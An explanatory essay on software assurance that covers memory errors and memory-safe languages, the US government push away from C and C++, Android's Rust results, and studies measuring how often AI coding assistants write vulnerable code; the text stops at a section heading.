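# From memory-safe languages to unread AI-written code: how the grounds for trusting software changed

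## How software came to be trusted, and what memory safety means

Software assurance is justified confidence, and the evidence for it, that software does what it should and is free of vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker can use to do harm. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a similar definition that covers both deliberate and accidental flaws. For decades, people wrote software, other people checked it, and tools helped both. In the years before 2025, many organisations also turned to memory-safe languages, which rule out one large and dangerous class of programming mistakes. These practices developed when people wrote nearly all code. AI systems that write software have since reopened the question of what should justify confidence in a program.

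Assurance is always a matter of degree. In *Software Assurance Measurement*, Woody and Ellison (2017) assume that software is never free of defects, and they cite an American average of about 6,000 defects per million lines of code. Many defects only annoy users, but some are vulnerabilities, and the developer rarely knows in advance which. So the developer gathers evidence at each stage, from requirements and design to finished code, until the remaining doubt seems tolerable.

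### The usual evidence

In May 2021 a US executive order gave NIST 60 days to recommend minimum standards for software testing. The resulting paper, *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (Black, Guttman and Okun, 2021), is a useful record of accepted practice because it was meant to list techniques that developers should already have been using.

Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected results. The choice of inputs matters because only the smallest programs can be tested on every input. Some test cases come from the specification, including what the software must refuse to do, and others come from knowledge of the code. Black and colleagues imagine a program that must handle up to a million items, whose programmer chose to store 100 or fewer items differently from larger numbers. Tests with exactly 99,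 100 and 101 items are then useful, though the specification doesn't mention that threshold. The guidelines call for tests that execute at least 80 percent of the program's statements, but warn that even very high coverage guarantees little. For example, a test can execute every line of "if the user is an administrator, show the menu" without trying a user who isn't an administrator.

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it fail. A fuzzer may alter existing inputs at random or build new ones from a description of the correct format, and it needs little supervision once set up. Each failure it finds comes with the input that caused it, so a developer can reproduce the bug. But a fuzzer usually detects only obvious failures such as crashes, so it would usually miss a bug that made a banking program show one customer another customer's statement.

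Static analysis is automatic inspection of source code for suspicious patterns without running it. It works on very large programs, and a team can repeat it every night. However, it raises false alarms and misses some kinds of flaw. Black and colleagues single out authentication, access control and the misuse of cryptography as areas where such tools struggle. Those areas call for code review, in which someone other than the author reads the code and checks, for instance, whether it requires authorisation everywhere it should.

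In certification, an outside party checks a product, or the process used to make it, against a published standard and vouches for the result. A certificate is therefore only as reliable as the tests, analysis and reading behind it. Black and colleagues mention certification only briefly, as one source of assurance about third-party components, along with badges based partly on what a project reports about itself.

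### Two memory errors

All these methods are ways to look for mistakes people have already made. Memory safety works differently, and understanding why it mattered requires knowing a little about how programs use memory.

A running program keeps its data in memory, a long row of numbered cells. One region, the stack, holds the variables of whichever functions are running, and each function's space is released when that function ends. Another region, the heap, holds data whose size may change or isn't known beforehand, such as text that a user types. To use the heap, the program requests space and receives a pointer, which is the address of that space. In the languages C and C++, the programmer must keep track of how large each piece of memory is and when to release it.

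A program is memory safe if it only reads and writes memory it is allowed to use at that moment. *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (2023), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and seven partner agencies, compares a violation to asking for item 11, or item −1, from a list of ten. Unless something blocks the request, the program may return data from another list.

The classic violation of the limits of a piece of memory is the buffer overflow. Two lines of C are enough:

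```c
char name[128];        /* room for 128 characters */
strcpy(name, input);   /* copies input, however long it is */
```

The function `strcpy` copies characters until it reaches the zero byte that marks the end of a C string, without checking the size of the destination. If `input` is 300 characters long, the program writes 173 bytes past the end of `name`, overwriting whatever is stored there. Careful programmers make the mistake too. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute maintains secure coding rules for C. Its *STR31-C. Guarantee that storage for strings has sufficient space for character data* includes an example of a loop that stops at the limit but leaves no room for the final zero byte, so it writes one byte past the end.

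A use-after-free is a mistake of timing, in which a program uses memory it has already given back:

```c
for (struct node *n = head; n != NULL; n = n->next)
    free(n);           /* gives n back; the loop then reads n->next */
```

One example of a memory error is a loop that frees a linked list, a chain of items in which each item holds the address of the next. The loop frees an item and then reads the next item's address from the memory it has just freed. CMU SEI's *MEM30-C. Do not access freed memory* takes the example from Brian Kernighan and Dennis Ritchie, who made the error deliberately to teach the remedy, which is to copy the next item's address before freeing the current item. The bug is easy to overlook because freed memory often keeps its old contents for a while. The program may pass every test and fail months later, when the memory manager has reused the space. In a large program,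 the line that frees the memory and the line that uses it are typically far apart, so a reviewer who reads only one of them sees nothing wrong.

Both errors lead to undefined behavior, which means that the program has broken a basic rule of the language and the language no longer guarantees anything about what the program does. The program might crash or carry on with corrupted data, but an attacker may also be able to choose what happens. Next to a function's variables, the stack usually holds the address where the program should continue when the function ends. An attacker who overwrites that address can send the processor somewhere else. With a use-after-free, the attacker tries to put their own data in the freed space so that the program later treats it as the program's data. Either way, the attacker may be able to run code with all the program's permissions.

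This is why attackers value memory errors, which are also the most common type of disclosed vulnerability. An ordinary logic mistake tends to expose whatever that logic guarded, while a memory error in a minor feature can give an attacker control of the whole program. CISA describes a malformed image file that opens a command line on the victim's machine. CMU SEI lists a buffer overflow in Sudo, a standard Linux tool that lets permitted users run commands as administrator, as CVE-2021-3156, its number in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The flaw let an ordinary user take full control of the machine. *It Is Time to Standardize Principles and Practices for Software Memory Safety*, a 2025 article with twenty-one co-authors from universities and industry, attributes decades of malware and attacks on critical infrastructure to such flaws.

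Engineers built defences around unsafe code. Some systems mark regions of memory as data so that the processor will not execute anything stored there. Attackers responded by stringing together fragments of code already in the program. Other systems randomise the layout of memory each time a program starts, but attackers found ways to make programs reveal addresses. CISA still recommends these measures for old code, though they only make memory errors harder to exploit and do not remove them.

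### How memory-safe languages prevent them

A memory-safe language is one whose compiler or runtime enforces memory safety by default. The compiler translates source code into instructions for the processor, and the runtime is the code that supports a program while it runs. Java, C#, Go, Python, JavaScript and Rust are all memory-safe, though they do not all work in the same way.

Bounds checking is the main protection against buffer overflows. The language records the length of each array and compares every requested position with that length before accessing memory. A request for item 11 in an array of 10 then produces an error or stops the program. This prevents an attacker from writing over neighbouring memory, though an attacker who can stop a server at will can still keep its users out.

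Use-after-free bugs need a different remedy, which in most memory-safe languages is garbage collection. The programmer never frees memory. The runtime regularly searches for data that the program can no longer reach and reclaims only that, so no usable pointer to freed memory remains. This takes extra processor time and memory, and it pauses the program at moments the programmer cannot predict. CISA considers the effect negligible on modern hardware but still relevant for small embedded devices and for systems that must respond within a fixed time. This is partly why C and C++ remained widely used for operating systems and other demanding software.

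Rust manages memory without manual freeing or a garbage collector. *What Is Ownership?*, a chapter of Rust's official book, sets out three rules. Each value has an owner, normally a variable. It has only one owner at a time. When the owner goes out of scope, meaning that the program leaves the part of the code where the variable exists, Rust frees the memory. If the programmer assigns a heap value such as a string to a second variable, ownership moves there and the first variable becomes invalid. Otherwise the same memory would be freed once for each variable, an error known as a double free, which attackers can exploit.

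The same thing happens when a program passes a string to a function that takes ownership of it. Here is a use-after-free as a Rust programmer might try to write it:

```rust
let text = String::from("hello");
drop(text);            // takes ownership and frees the memory
println!("{text}");    // error: the program will not compile
```

The compiler detects that `text` no longer holds a value after the second line, so it does not produce a program. A C compiler would normally accept the equivalent code.

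With ownership alone, a function that only measures the length of a string would have to take ownership of the string and then hand it back. Rust avoids this awkwardness by allowing borrowing, in which a function receives a reference that gives it access to a value without owning it. The compiler's borrow checker enforces the rules for these references. According to Rust's *References and Borrowing*, a value may have, at any one time, either one reference that can change it or any number that can only read it. No reference may outlive the value it refers to.

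Brown University's *References and Borrowing*, an adapted edition of the same book, uses a growable list to show why reading and changing should exclude each other. A program takes a reference to one item and then adds another item to the list. If the list has run out of room, it must move to a larger space, and the reference now points to memory that has been freed. Using that reference is a use-after-free, even though the programmer never explicitly freed the memory. The borrow checker rejects the program because it tries to change the list while a reference to it is still in use. The rule also prevents data races, in which two parts of a program access the same data at the same time, at least one of them changes it, and nothing coordinates them.

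Ownership and borrowing rules do not slow the program down when it runs, because the compiler checks them beforehand. Developers, however, have to learn the rules and rearrange their code until the compiler accepts it. Bounds checks often have to happen while the program runs, since the position requested may depend on the input.

### What unsafe blocks permit

The Rust compiler rejects code that it cannot prove follows the rules, even if the code is correct. The official book on Rust gives the example of a function that splits a list in two and allows changes to both parts. This is harmless because the parts do not overlap, but the borrow checker rejects the function because it borrows the same list twice. The compiler cannot check some other tasks at all. An operating system must address hardware directly, and a Rust program that calls a C library depends on code that is not bound by Rust's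 rules.

For these cases Rust has unsafe code: marked parts of a program in which the programmer, not the compiler, must guarantee memory safety. An unsafe block does not turn the borrow checker off. References inside it remain subject to the usual rules. The block permits five additional operations that the compiler does not check for memory safety:

- following a raw pointer, an address that may be invalid;
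- calling a function marked as unsafe;
- reading or changing a global variable that can change;
- implementing an unsafe trait, a set of behaviours that comes with promises the compiler cannot verify;
- reading the fields of a union, a piece of memory that can hold different types of data at different times.

Programmers usually keep such blocks small and wrap them in ordinary functions. The list-splitting function checks that the dividing point lies within the list before running its unsafe code, so other programmers can call it from safe code without checking the dividing point themselves. By convention, a comment beginning with SAFETY explains why the block is sound.

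If a Rust program has a memory error, the cause should lie in an unsafe block, so a reviewer can concentrate on a small fraction of the code. But safe Rust is only as safe as the unsafe code it depends on, including any C libraries it calls, and CISA expects most developers to keep mixing safe and unsafe languages for the foreseeable future. Rust's guarantee also covers only memory safety, so a program that passes every compiler check can still have other flaws, such as a login check that admits the wrong person.

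### Five assumptions behind assurance before 2025

Reviews, tests and compilers worked under conditions that people seldom stated. Some of these conditions appear in the official guidance, and readers have to infer others from it.

1. The author understood the code. The tests with 99, 100 and 101 items exist only if someone knows that the program changes its method at 100. Unsafe Rust depends on this understanding even more directly. A programmer who calls an unsafe function is in effect declaring, as the official Rust book explains, that they have read its documentation and met its conditions. The compiler takes their word for it.

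2. Someone else read the code before release. In many projects the occasion was the pull request, a proposed set of changes to a code base, submitted for checking before it is merged. This was more a custom than a rule. Black and colleagues do not include a full reading of the code in their minimum standard. They suggest manual review of small, risky pieces, typically under 100 lines, and leave most of the rest to automated checks.

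3. Writing and rewriting code were slow and costly. CISA told manufacturers to expect significant investment and years of planning if they moved to memory-safe languages, and advised them to begin with new and smaller projects. In 2025 ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?* still carried a commentator's warning that rewriting systems would be neither cheap nor easy. Slowness had a useful side effect, since reviewers had to keep up only with what other people could write.

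4. A reviewer's mistakes were largely independent of the author's. Suppose an author leaves a certain kind of flaw in one change out of five, and a reviewer overlooks that kind of flaw one time in five. If the two failures are unrelated, one change in 25 goes out with the flaw. If the reviewer has exactly the author's blind spots, the figure stays at one in five and the review has achieved nothing. The advice that someone other than the author should do the reading makes most sense on the first supposition. Black and colleagues give similar advice about tools: run more than one static analyser, because each is good at finding different weaknesses. How independent two human programmers really are is another matter. People who trained on the same textbooks presumably share some of their errors.

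5. Finding exploitable bugs took scarce experts. Black and colleagues describe penetration testing, the practice of attacking a system in order to find its weaknesses, as the work of humans who bring their own knowledge and expertise to the tools. Defenders felt the shortage as well: development teams told CISA that memory errors were among the hardest bugs to diagnose, and often took their most senior people away from other work. The assumption was never wholly true, because fuzzers had already automated part of the search, and Black and colleagues urge developers to fuzz before release precisely because attackers can run the same tools. But CISA's case for memory-safe languages was partly an economic one. Remove the easiest class of flaw, and attackers must spend more to find another.

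## 2019 to 2025: new code moves to memory-safe languages

### The 70 percent figure

The case for changing languages began with Microsoft's count of its own vulnerabilities. According to GrammaTech's *Memory safety issues are still the leading source of security vulnerabilities*, the Microsoft engineer Matt Miller told the BlueHat IL security conference on 7 February 2019 that memory errors caused about 70 percent of the vulnerabilities his company patched. Microsoft repeated the figure that July in *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019). The figure is a share of the vulnerabilities that Microsoft fixed and entered in the CVE catalogue from 2006 to 2018, so it gives minor and critical flaws equal weight and leaves out most bugs that developers caught before release.

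Google's Chromium project, which produces the code behind the Chrome browser, found the same share in 2020 using a different count. Its *Memory safety* analyzed 912 security bugs rated high or critical that had affected the browser's stable version since 2015. Around 70 percent were memory errors, and half of those were use-after-free bugs. Google's *An update on memory safety in Chrome* (2021) put the share at "more than 70%".

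CISA's December 2023 guide also cites two smaller counts. In an analysis of bugs at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, 32 of 34 high or critical bugs were memory errors. Of the zero-days (flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists) that Google's Project Zero team analysed for 2021, 67 percent were memory errors.

These counts agree well, considering how differently the teams chose what to include. But the two best-known counts cover large products with a great deal of C and C++, so they don't measure the share for software in general. A web application in Python would have few memory errors of its own and plenty of other flaws. People who repeated the figure tended to leave out this qualification, and by 2024 Google was calling 70 percent the "industry norm".

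*We need a safer systems programming language* (2019), by Microsoft engineers, points out that the company's figure had also barely moved in over a decade, despite intense code review, training and static analysis. One of its examples, CVE-2018-8301 in the Edge browser, suggests why. The program correctly checked a position within a string, but a later step could change the string's length before the program copied the data. If that happened, the check no longer protected the copy, which wrote outside the permitted memory. Moving the check closer to the copy was an easy fix, but the engineers warned that ordinary tidying of the code could separate the two again.

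### Official advice and the 2026 deadline

The US National Security Agency (NSA) published guidance on memory safety in November 2022. In the revised version, *Software Memory Safety* (2023), the NSA advised organisations to consider moving from C and C++ to memory-safe languages when possible. It acknowledged that the move "is not trivial", because programmers need retraining and work more slowly in a language they have just learned.

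In December 2023, CISA and its partner agencies asked every software manufacturer to publish a memory-safety roadmap with dated phases, a training plan and a date after which the company would write new code only in a memory-safe language. They also asked manufacturers to explain how they would handle the C and C++ libraries their products depend on, and to commit to labelling every CVE with its CWE, the catalogue entry for that type of weakness. Without those labels, outsiders can't tell whether memory errors are declining. The agencies wanted the chief executive or another business leader to sign the roadmap because they considered memory safety a question of business strategy.

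In February 2024 the White House Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) addressed engineers directly in a report, *Back to the Building Blocks* (2024). The White House's announcement (2024) quoted Anjana Rajan, an assistant national cyber director, who blamed memory errors for famous attacks from the Morris worm of 1988 to the Blastpass exploit of 2023. The report states the 70 percent figure more carefully than most documents, using the qualifiers "up to 70 percent" and "in some cases" and applying it only to patched vulnerabilities in memory-unsafe languages. For existing products, ONCD suggested a hybrid approach in which developers identify the riskiest functions or libraries and rewrite those first.

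ONCD treated space systems as an exception. Their software must work closely with the hardware, run with predictable timing and not use a garbage collector. C and C++ were the most widely used languages that met all three requirements. Rust met them too, but nobody had yet proven it in space.

Later that year, CISA and the FBI added a deadline to the request in guidance for makers of software used in critical infrastructure. They called it "dangerous" to develop products in memory-unsafe languages where a safe alternative was readily available, as TechRadar's *US government wants businesses to stop using C and C++* reported. According to Crouse (2024), in TechRepublic's *Software Makers Encouraged to Stop Using C/C++ by 2026*, manufacturers should have three things by 1 January 2026: a roadmap for existing products that put the most important components first, a demonstration that the roadmap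 would reduce memory errors, and evidence of reasonable effort in following it. Products near the end of their support were exempt.

The agencies updated the document in January 2025 after public comment, and CISA (2025) described it as voluntary. The NSA and CISA issued another joint guide to memory-safe languages in June 2025. Neither document was legally binding, so manufacturers were not legally required to have a roadmap by January 2026.

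### Why Google changed new code first

The official advice was hard for manufacturers to apply to existing code, because large products contain millions of lines of C and C++. Cybersecurity Dive cites an estimate by the FBI and CISA that more than half of critical open-source projects use memory-unsafe languages. Replacing all that code would take decades, but Google argued that safety did not require it and that a company could leave most old code alone.

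The argument, which Google set out in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), depends on how long vulnerabilities survive. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, studied 5,914 CVEs in 11 open-source projects, including Linux, Firefox and Chromium. They measured the time from the change that introduced each vulnerability to the change that fixed it. For 1,171 CVEs, existing records identified the change responsible, and for most of the others the researchers estimated the date from the history of the affected lines. The average lifetime was 1,501.47 days, or about four years, and the lifetimes closely followed an exponential distribution:

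```text
f(x) = (1 / 1501.47) × e^(−x / 1501.47)      x = lifetime in days
```

An exponential distribution means that a vulnerability's chance of being fixed next month does not depend on how long it has survived. The share still in the code after *x* days is e^(−x/1501.47), so half are gone after 1,041 days. Google also used a shorter average lifetime of 2.5 years, based on Android and Chromium. The table applies both rates to a batch of new code that starts with 1,000 vulnerabilities.

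| Age of the code | Remaining, 2.5-year average | Remaining, 4.1-year average |
|---|---:|---:|
| New | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2.5 years | 368 | 544 |
| 5 years | 135 | 296 |
| 10 years | 18 | 88 |

Five-year-old code thus has 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities than new code at the faster rate and 3.4 times fewer at the slower one, matching the two figures in Google's post. At the faster rate, rewriting the ten-year-old batch in Rust would remove 18 vulnerabilities, while writing the next batch in Rust would prevent most of the 1,000 it would otherwise contain.

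The number of memory errors can therefore fall quickly even if nobody rewrites the old code. A project that introduces 1,000 memory errors a year and fixes them after 2.5 years on average will have about 2,500 in its code at any time. If all new code became memory-safe at once, about 1,680 would remain after a year and 340 after five. Google simulated a slower change, in which the code base doubled every six years and new development took ten years to move to safe languages. The amount of unsafe code kept growing for part of that time, but the number of memory errors had dropped sharply by the end.

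Vulnerabilities "decay" only because people find and fix them, so the rate depends on how hard people look. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that vulnerabilities last about two years on average in Chromium and seven in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. By the same formula, five-year-old code would be about 11 times safer than new code in Chromium but only twice as safe in OpenSSL. A company with an old, neglected C library therefore has much more to gain from rewriting it than Google's averages imply.

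The data also exclude vulnerabilities that nobody has found, because these have no recorded lifetime. The exponential curve fits less well beyond about 5,000 days.

Alexopoulos and colleagues were less optimistic than Google about the trend. The average age of the vulnerabilities that developers fixed rose by about 43 days each year. The researchers thought it more likely that projects were introducing vulnerabilities at least as fast as they removed them than that developers were catching up and had only old flaws left to fix. Catching up should have changed the shape of the distribution, which stayed the same. Their view is consistent with Google's recommendation, since the remedy for a steady supply of new flaws is to stop introducing them.

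Two other findings support the argument. Alexopoulos and colleagues found no significant difference in lifetime between types of vulnerability within Linux, Chromium and Firefox, so it is reasonable to apply a general rate to memory errors. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, found that both products became less vulnerable as they aged, though developers did not necessarily write more secure code than before. Google's case against rewriting also assumed that rewriting was expensive, an assumption that coding agents would test in 2026.

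### What happened in Android

Android, Google's phone operating system, is the largest published trial of this approach. Around 2019 its developers began to favour memory-safe languages for new code. They used Java and Kotlin, as well as Rust for tasks that had previously required C or C++.

Memory errors made up 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24 percent in 2024. The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, according to the security company ThreatDown. It rose slightly in 2023, which Google attributed to an unusually high number of reports. For 2024, Google projected 36, based on the 27 it had counted by September. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that the share fell below 20 percent for the first time in 2025. It was published in November, but Android's 90-day patching period meant that few further cases were likely to change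 the year's total.

The fall happened even though most of Android's code was still memory-unsafe in 2024, as the decay argument predicts. Google was also hardening its old C and C++ code, which it says may have helped, so this isn't a clean test. Still, a drop of more than 80 percent in five years is hard to explain without the change of language, especially since Microsoft's share stayed level for over a decade despite review, training and analysis.

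If the counts and percentages cover the same vulnerabilities, Android's vulnerabilities other than memory errors rose from about 70 in 2019 to about 114 in 2024. The system grew over those years and researchers may have searched it harder, so the rise doesn't show that the code got worse. But it does mean that the improvement was limited to memory errors.

Vander Stoep compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size by Google's own Android developers, many of whom worked in both languages. Rust changes needed about 20 percent fewer revisions and spent about 25 percent less time in code review, although Android's developers had expected security to slow them down, as it usually does. The widest gap was in rollbacks, where a team withdraws a change that has caused trouble. For medium and large changes, the rollback rate in Rust was about a quarter of the rate in C++. In the first three quarters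 of 2025, Android gained slightly more new Rust code than new C++ code.

The comparison doesn't rule out other explanations, because developers did not choose the language at random. A team starting a new component in Rust may have an easier job than one changing a fifteen-year-old component in C++, and matching changes by size doesn't remove that difference. Vander Stoep suspects that growing expertise explains part of the improvement in review times between 2023 and 2024. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that Rust slowed experienced developers down.

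### One bug in five million lines

In 2025 Android came close to releasing its first memory-safety vulnerability in Rust. The bug, CVE-2025-48530, was a buffer overflow in unsafe Rust code in CrabbyAVIF, a library that reads images in the AVIF format. Google fixed it before any public release and gave it a CVE number anyway, so the patch would get priority.

An older kind of defence had already made the bug harmless on many devices. Scudo, Android's default memory allocator, surrounds large blocks of memory with guard pages, which are regions no program may access. The overflow hit a guard page and crashed the program instead of silently corrupting other data. The crash reports did not show that an overflow was the cause, which slowed the investigation. Google has since corrected the reports.

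Vander Stoep used the near-miss to estimate vulnerability density, the number of vulnerabilities per million lines of code. Android contained roughly 5 million lines of Rust, so one vulnerability gives a density of 0.2. He puts the historical density for C and C++ at about 1,000, which is 5,000 times as high, though Google claims only "more than 1000x".

Google was right to round down, since an estimate based on a single bug could easily be several times too high or too low. Even if Android's Rust code should have produced an average of 4.7 such bugs by now, there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing one or none. An average of 4.7 would mean a density of about 0.95 per million lines, and the ratio would fall to about 1,050. Chance could therefore explain most of the gap between 5,000 and Google's more modest claim, but probably not much more.

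The age of the code also affects the comparison. New code generally has more flaws than old code, so comparing new Rust with older C++ should make Rust look worse. But people have also had less time to find the flaws in new code. If the average line of Android's Rust were only a year old, which is an assumption made for this test, and its vulnerabilities had the average lifetime of 2.5 years, about a third of them would have been found so far. The table applies these corrections.

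| Assumption about Android's Rust | Vulnerabilities per million lines | C and C++ density divided by Rust density |
|---|---:|---:|
| One bug in 5 million lines | 0.2 | 5,000 |
| A third of the flaws found so far | 0.6 | about 1,650 |
| An expected 4.7 bugs, where luck left one | 0.95 | about 1,050 |
| Both corrections together | 2.9 | about 350 |

Even in the table's harshest row, Rust is hundreds of times better than C and C++. The C and C++ figure may be a larger source of uncertainty, because Vander Stoep does not break it down by age or component. If it came mainly from code that researchers search especially hard, such as media players, the average for all of Android's C and C++ code would be lower, and so would every ratio in the table.

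About 4 percent of Android's Rust code, some 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks, which critics of Rust often point to. If those lines were as dangerous as C or C++, they should have produced about 200 vulnerabilities, but Google knows of one. Vander Stoep offers three likely reasons: most of Rust's checks still apply inside an unsafe block, programmers can reason about each small block separately, and reviewers give these blocks extra scrutiny.

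The last of those reasons limits how far the result applies to other projects. People wrote Android's Rust, and other people reviewed it, paying particular attention to the riskiest lines. The density estimate reflects both the language and those habits. A compiler applies the same rules to any author's code, but it can't replace careful review of unsafe blocks, so a team that skips that review should not expect Android's numbers.

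### Objections and replies

The most common objection was cost, which the agencies never denied. CISA replied that manufacturers already pay for memory errors through emergency patches and interrupted work, and that their customers pay again when they install the patches. Under the slogan "Interoperability is the new rewrite," Google proposed investing in ways for Rust and C++ to call each other safely, then adding new features in Rust beside the old code. It gave the Rust Foundation $1 million and developed tools to connect the languages. This approach makes the transition affordable, but the new Rust code still depends on the C and C++ code it calls.

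Skills are harder to acquire. CISA describes a cycle in which employers hire for the C and C++ code they already have, and universities teach what employers ask for. It advises companies to hire people who know several languages and train them with mentors and a short course, rather than wait for Rust experts. The NSA points out that an expert hired from outside also needs time to learn the existing code. Android's figures are encouraging here, but Google can afford its own Rust courses and attracts strong programmers. A small firm that maintains an industrial controller lacks these advantages and often has fewer suitable tools.

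The NSA accepts that a memory-safe language can slow software considerably by checking every array access, but notes that careful C programmers have to write similar checks by hand. Memory-safe code can make other protections unnecessary. Chromium runs risky components in a sandbox, a separate process with few permissions, which takes time and memory. When Google moved the browser's QR code generator to Rust, it could remove the sandbox, and the generator became 20 times faster.

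The most serious alternative was to make C++ itself safer. Its main advantage is that it protects code nobody is going to rewrite. Chromium's developers planned to pursue it alongside safer languages by adding bounds checks to their libraries, using garbage collection more widely in C++ and possibly banning raw pointers. Apple modified its C compiler to protect iBoot, the program that starts an iPhone, and Microsoft developed an extension of C with additional checks. CISA considers such work a useful mitigation, though it cites an outside analysis suggesting that Apple's version may noticeably slow programs and increase their memory use.

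Microsoft's engineers replied that C++ already had a type, `span`, that can enforce bounds checks, but developers had to choose to use it, and a large organisation struggles to make everyone do so. They considered use-after-free bugs a harder problem because, in a program as complex as a browser, it is nearly impossible to prove from the source code that such a bug won't return. Hardened C++ can address the first problem by making bounds checks the default, but preventing use-after-free bugs requires ownership rules like Rust's, garbage collection or special hardware. Chromium's developers expected that making C++ safer would significantly change how people write it and make programs somewhat slower.

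Hardware can also help protect old code. With Arm's Memory Tagging Extension, the system tags each piece of memory it hands out, and the processor raises an error if a program tries to use that memory with the wrong tag. Arm estimates that this reduces performance by 1 to 2 percent. ONCD considers the method effective for detecting memory errors but not a complete defence. CHERI, a more ambitious design from SRI International and the University of Cambridge, changes how software accesses memory. Arm shipped a prototype processor based on it in January 2022, with support from a British programme that combined £70 million of public money with £117 million from industry.

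These routes can be used together. *It Is Time to Standardize Principles and Practices for Software Memory Safety* proposes standards that would cover hardware protection and formal methods as well as languages, so that a manufacturer could achieve strong memory safety in more than one way. CISA expects hardware checks to remain useful even for Rust, because they also cover unsafe blocks.

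## 2021 to 2026: how often AI models write vulnerable code in tests

The people who wrote Android's Rust code had to satisfy a compiler and then a human reviewer. In 2021 GitHub's Copilot, an assistant built on a language model, began suggesting the next lines of a program as a developer typed, and the developer decided whether to keep them. Researchers soon began to measure how often these suggestions were vulnerable. By 2026 coding agents were building whole applications, and the rate at which leading agents produced code that was both working and secure ranged from about 12 percent in one test to 87 percent in another. Better models account for some of that range, but the choice of tasks probably accounts for more.

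### When a person still read the suggestions

Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues ran the best-known early test in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021). They gave Copilot 89 unfinished programs in Python, C and Verilog, a language for designing chips, and chose each one because a careless completion would contain a high-risk weakness. About 40 percent of the 1,689 completed programs were vulnerable, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of research on improving generated code. The researchers chose risky cases on purpose, which later papers sometimes fail to mention, so the figure is not an estimate for all the code Copilot wrote.

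Two user studies in 2022 tested people coding with and without an AI assistant, rather than models alone, and reached different conclusions. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people short tasks in Python, JavaScript and C, such as encrypting a text or querying a database. As Kadam recounts, participants with an assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe that it was secure. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues asked 58 students to program a shopping list in C as a linked list. Students with an assistant produced severe security bugs at a rate no more than 10 percent above that of students without one.

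Much of the disagreement comes from the tasks. Perry's participants had to make a security decision in nearly every task, such as choosing an encryption method, so one bad suggestion could make the whole answer insecure. Sandoval's students wrote an ordinary program in which the main danger was mishandling pointers, a mistake people often make without an assistant. The assistants also worked differently. Perry's participants described what they wanted in their own words, while Sandoval's students mostly accepted or rejected completions as they typed. Both samples were small, and each result could be right for its own setting.

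In 2024 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) again tested models without a human programmer. It gave five models the same 67 prompts for C code and checked the results with a tool that uses mathematical analysis to search for errors such as buffer overflows. Almost half of the programs contained bugs that an attacker might exploit.

### Veracode's series: 55 percent, then 56

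Veracode, a company that sells code-scanning tools, has run the same test on more than 150 models since 2025. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes the method. A model completes a partly written function, using a comment that explains what the function should do. There are 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four weaknesses. Each task has a secure and an insecure solution that both work, and the prompt doesn't mention security. Veracode's own static analysis tool inspects the result.

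SQL injection shows how two solutions can do the same job. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database:

```python
# insecure: the user's text becomes part of the command
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")

# secure: the database treats the user's text only as a value
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

For a user called Maria, both lines return the same record. An attacker who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can make the first line return every record in the table. Both lines pass a test that tries only ordinary names.

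The average pass rate was 55 percent in both the first report and spring 2026. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) puts it at 56 percent, while nearly all the code is now free of syntax errors. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed 68 percent of the tasks. According to Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026), six of the eleven models in this round scored between 50 and 53 percent, and the previous year's leader had reached 72 percent. The difference between 72 and 68 percent is about three tasks out of 80, so it could easily be chance.

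Large models averaged 53 percent and small ones 51, and models built for coding did no better than general ones. Models that reason step by step before answering did somewhat better, at 56 percent against 51. In the spring update, models did worst in Java, at 29 percent, compared with 57 to 62 percent in the other three languages. Veracode suspects this is because models learned from large amounts of Java code that predates modern security practice.

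The differences between weaknesses were larger still.

| Weakness | What an attacker can do | Pass rate, spring 2026 | Pass rate, 2026 report |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Insecure cryptography | Break an outdated method of encryption | 86% | 87% |
| SQL injection | Send their own commands to the database | 82% | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | Run their own script in another user's browser | 15% | 15% |
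| Log injection | Forge entries in the program's log | 13% | 12% |

The "55 percent secure" figure is thus an average across two weaknesses that models usually avoid and two that they rarely avoid. Veracode would have reported about 85 percent if it had tested only the first two, and about 14 percent if it had tested only the last two. Each weakness counts for a quarter of the total, a weighting that has no basis in real software. The test also leaves out memory errors, because all four languages are memory-safe.

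The published breakdowns don't quite match the headline figure of 56 percent either. With equal numbers of tasks, the four weaknesses average 49 percent. Large, medium and small models score 51 to 53 percent, so no mix of them can average 56. Veracode probably calculated the headline figure and the breakdowns from different sets of models. The flat trend may still be real, but a one-point change means little.

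Results also depend on how the code is checked, because static analysis can flag harmless code and miss many real weaknesses. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked 120 pieces of agent-written code that another scanner, Semgrep, had flagged. About 11 percent were truly vulnerable, 39 percent were risky under certain conditions and 50 percent were harmless. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which the scanner CodeQL found the expected weakness in 18 percent of Copilot's samples and people found it in 74 percent. Neither result concerns Veracode's tool, so they don't show whether its pass rate is too high or too low.

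Kadam tested 66 published techniques for improving generated code. Those aimed at security reduced scanner warnings far more often than they increased the share of code that both worked and withstood attack.

### Attacking the code instead of scanning it

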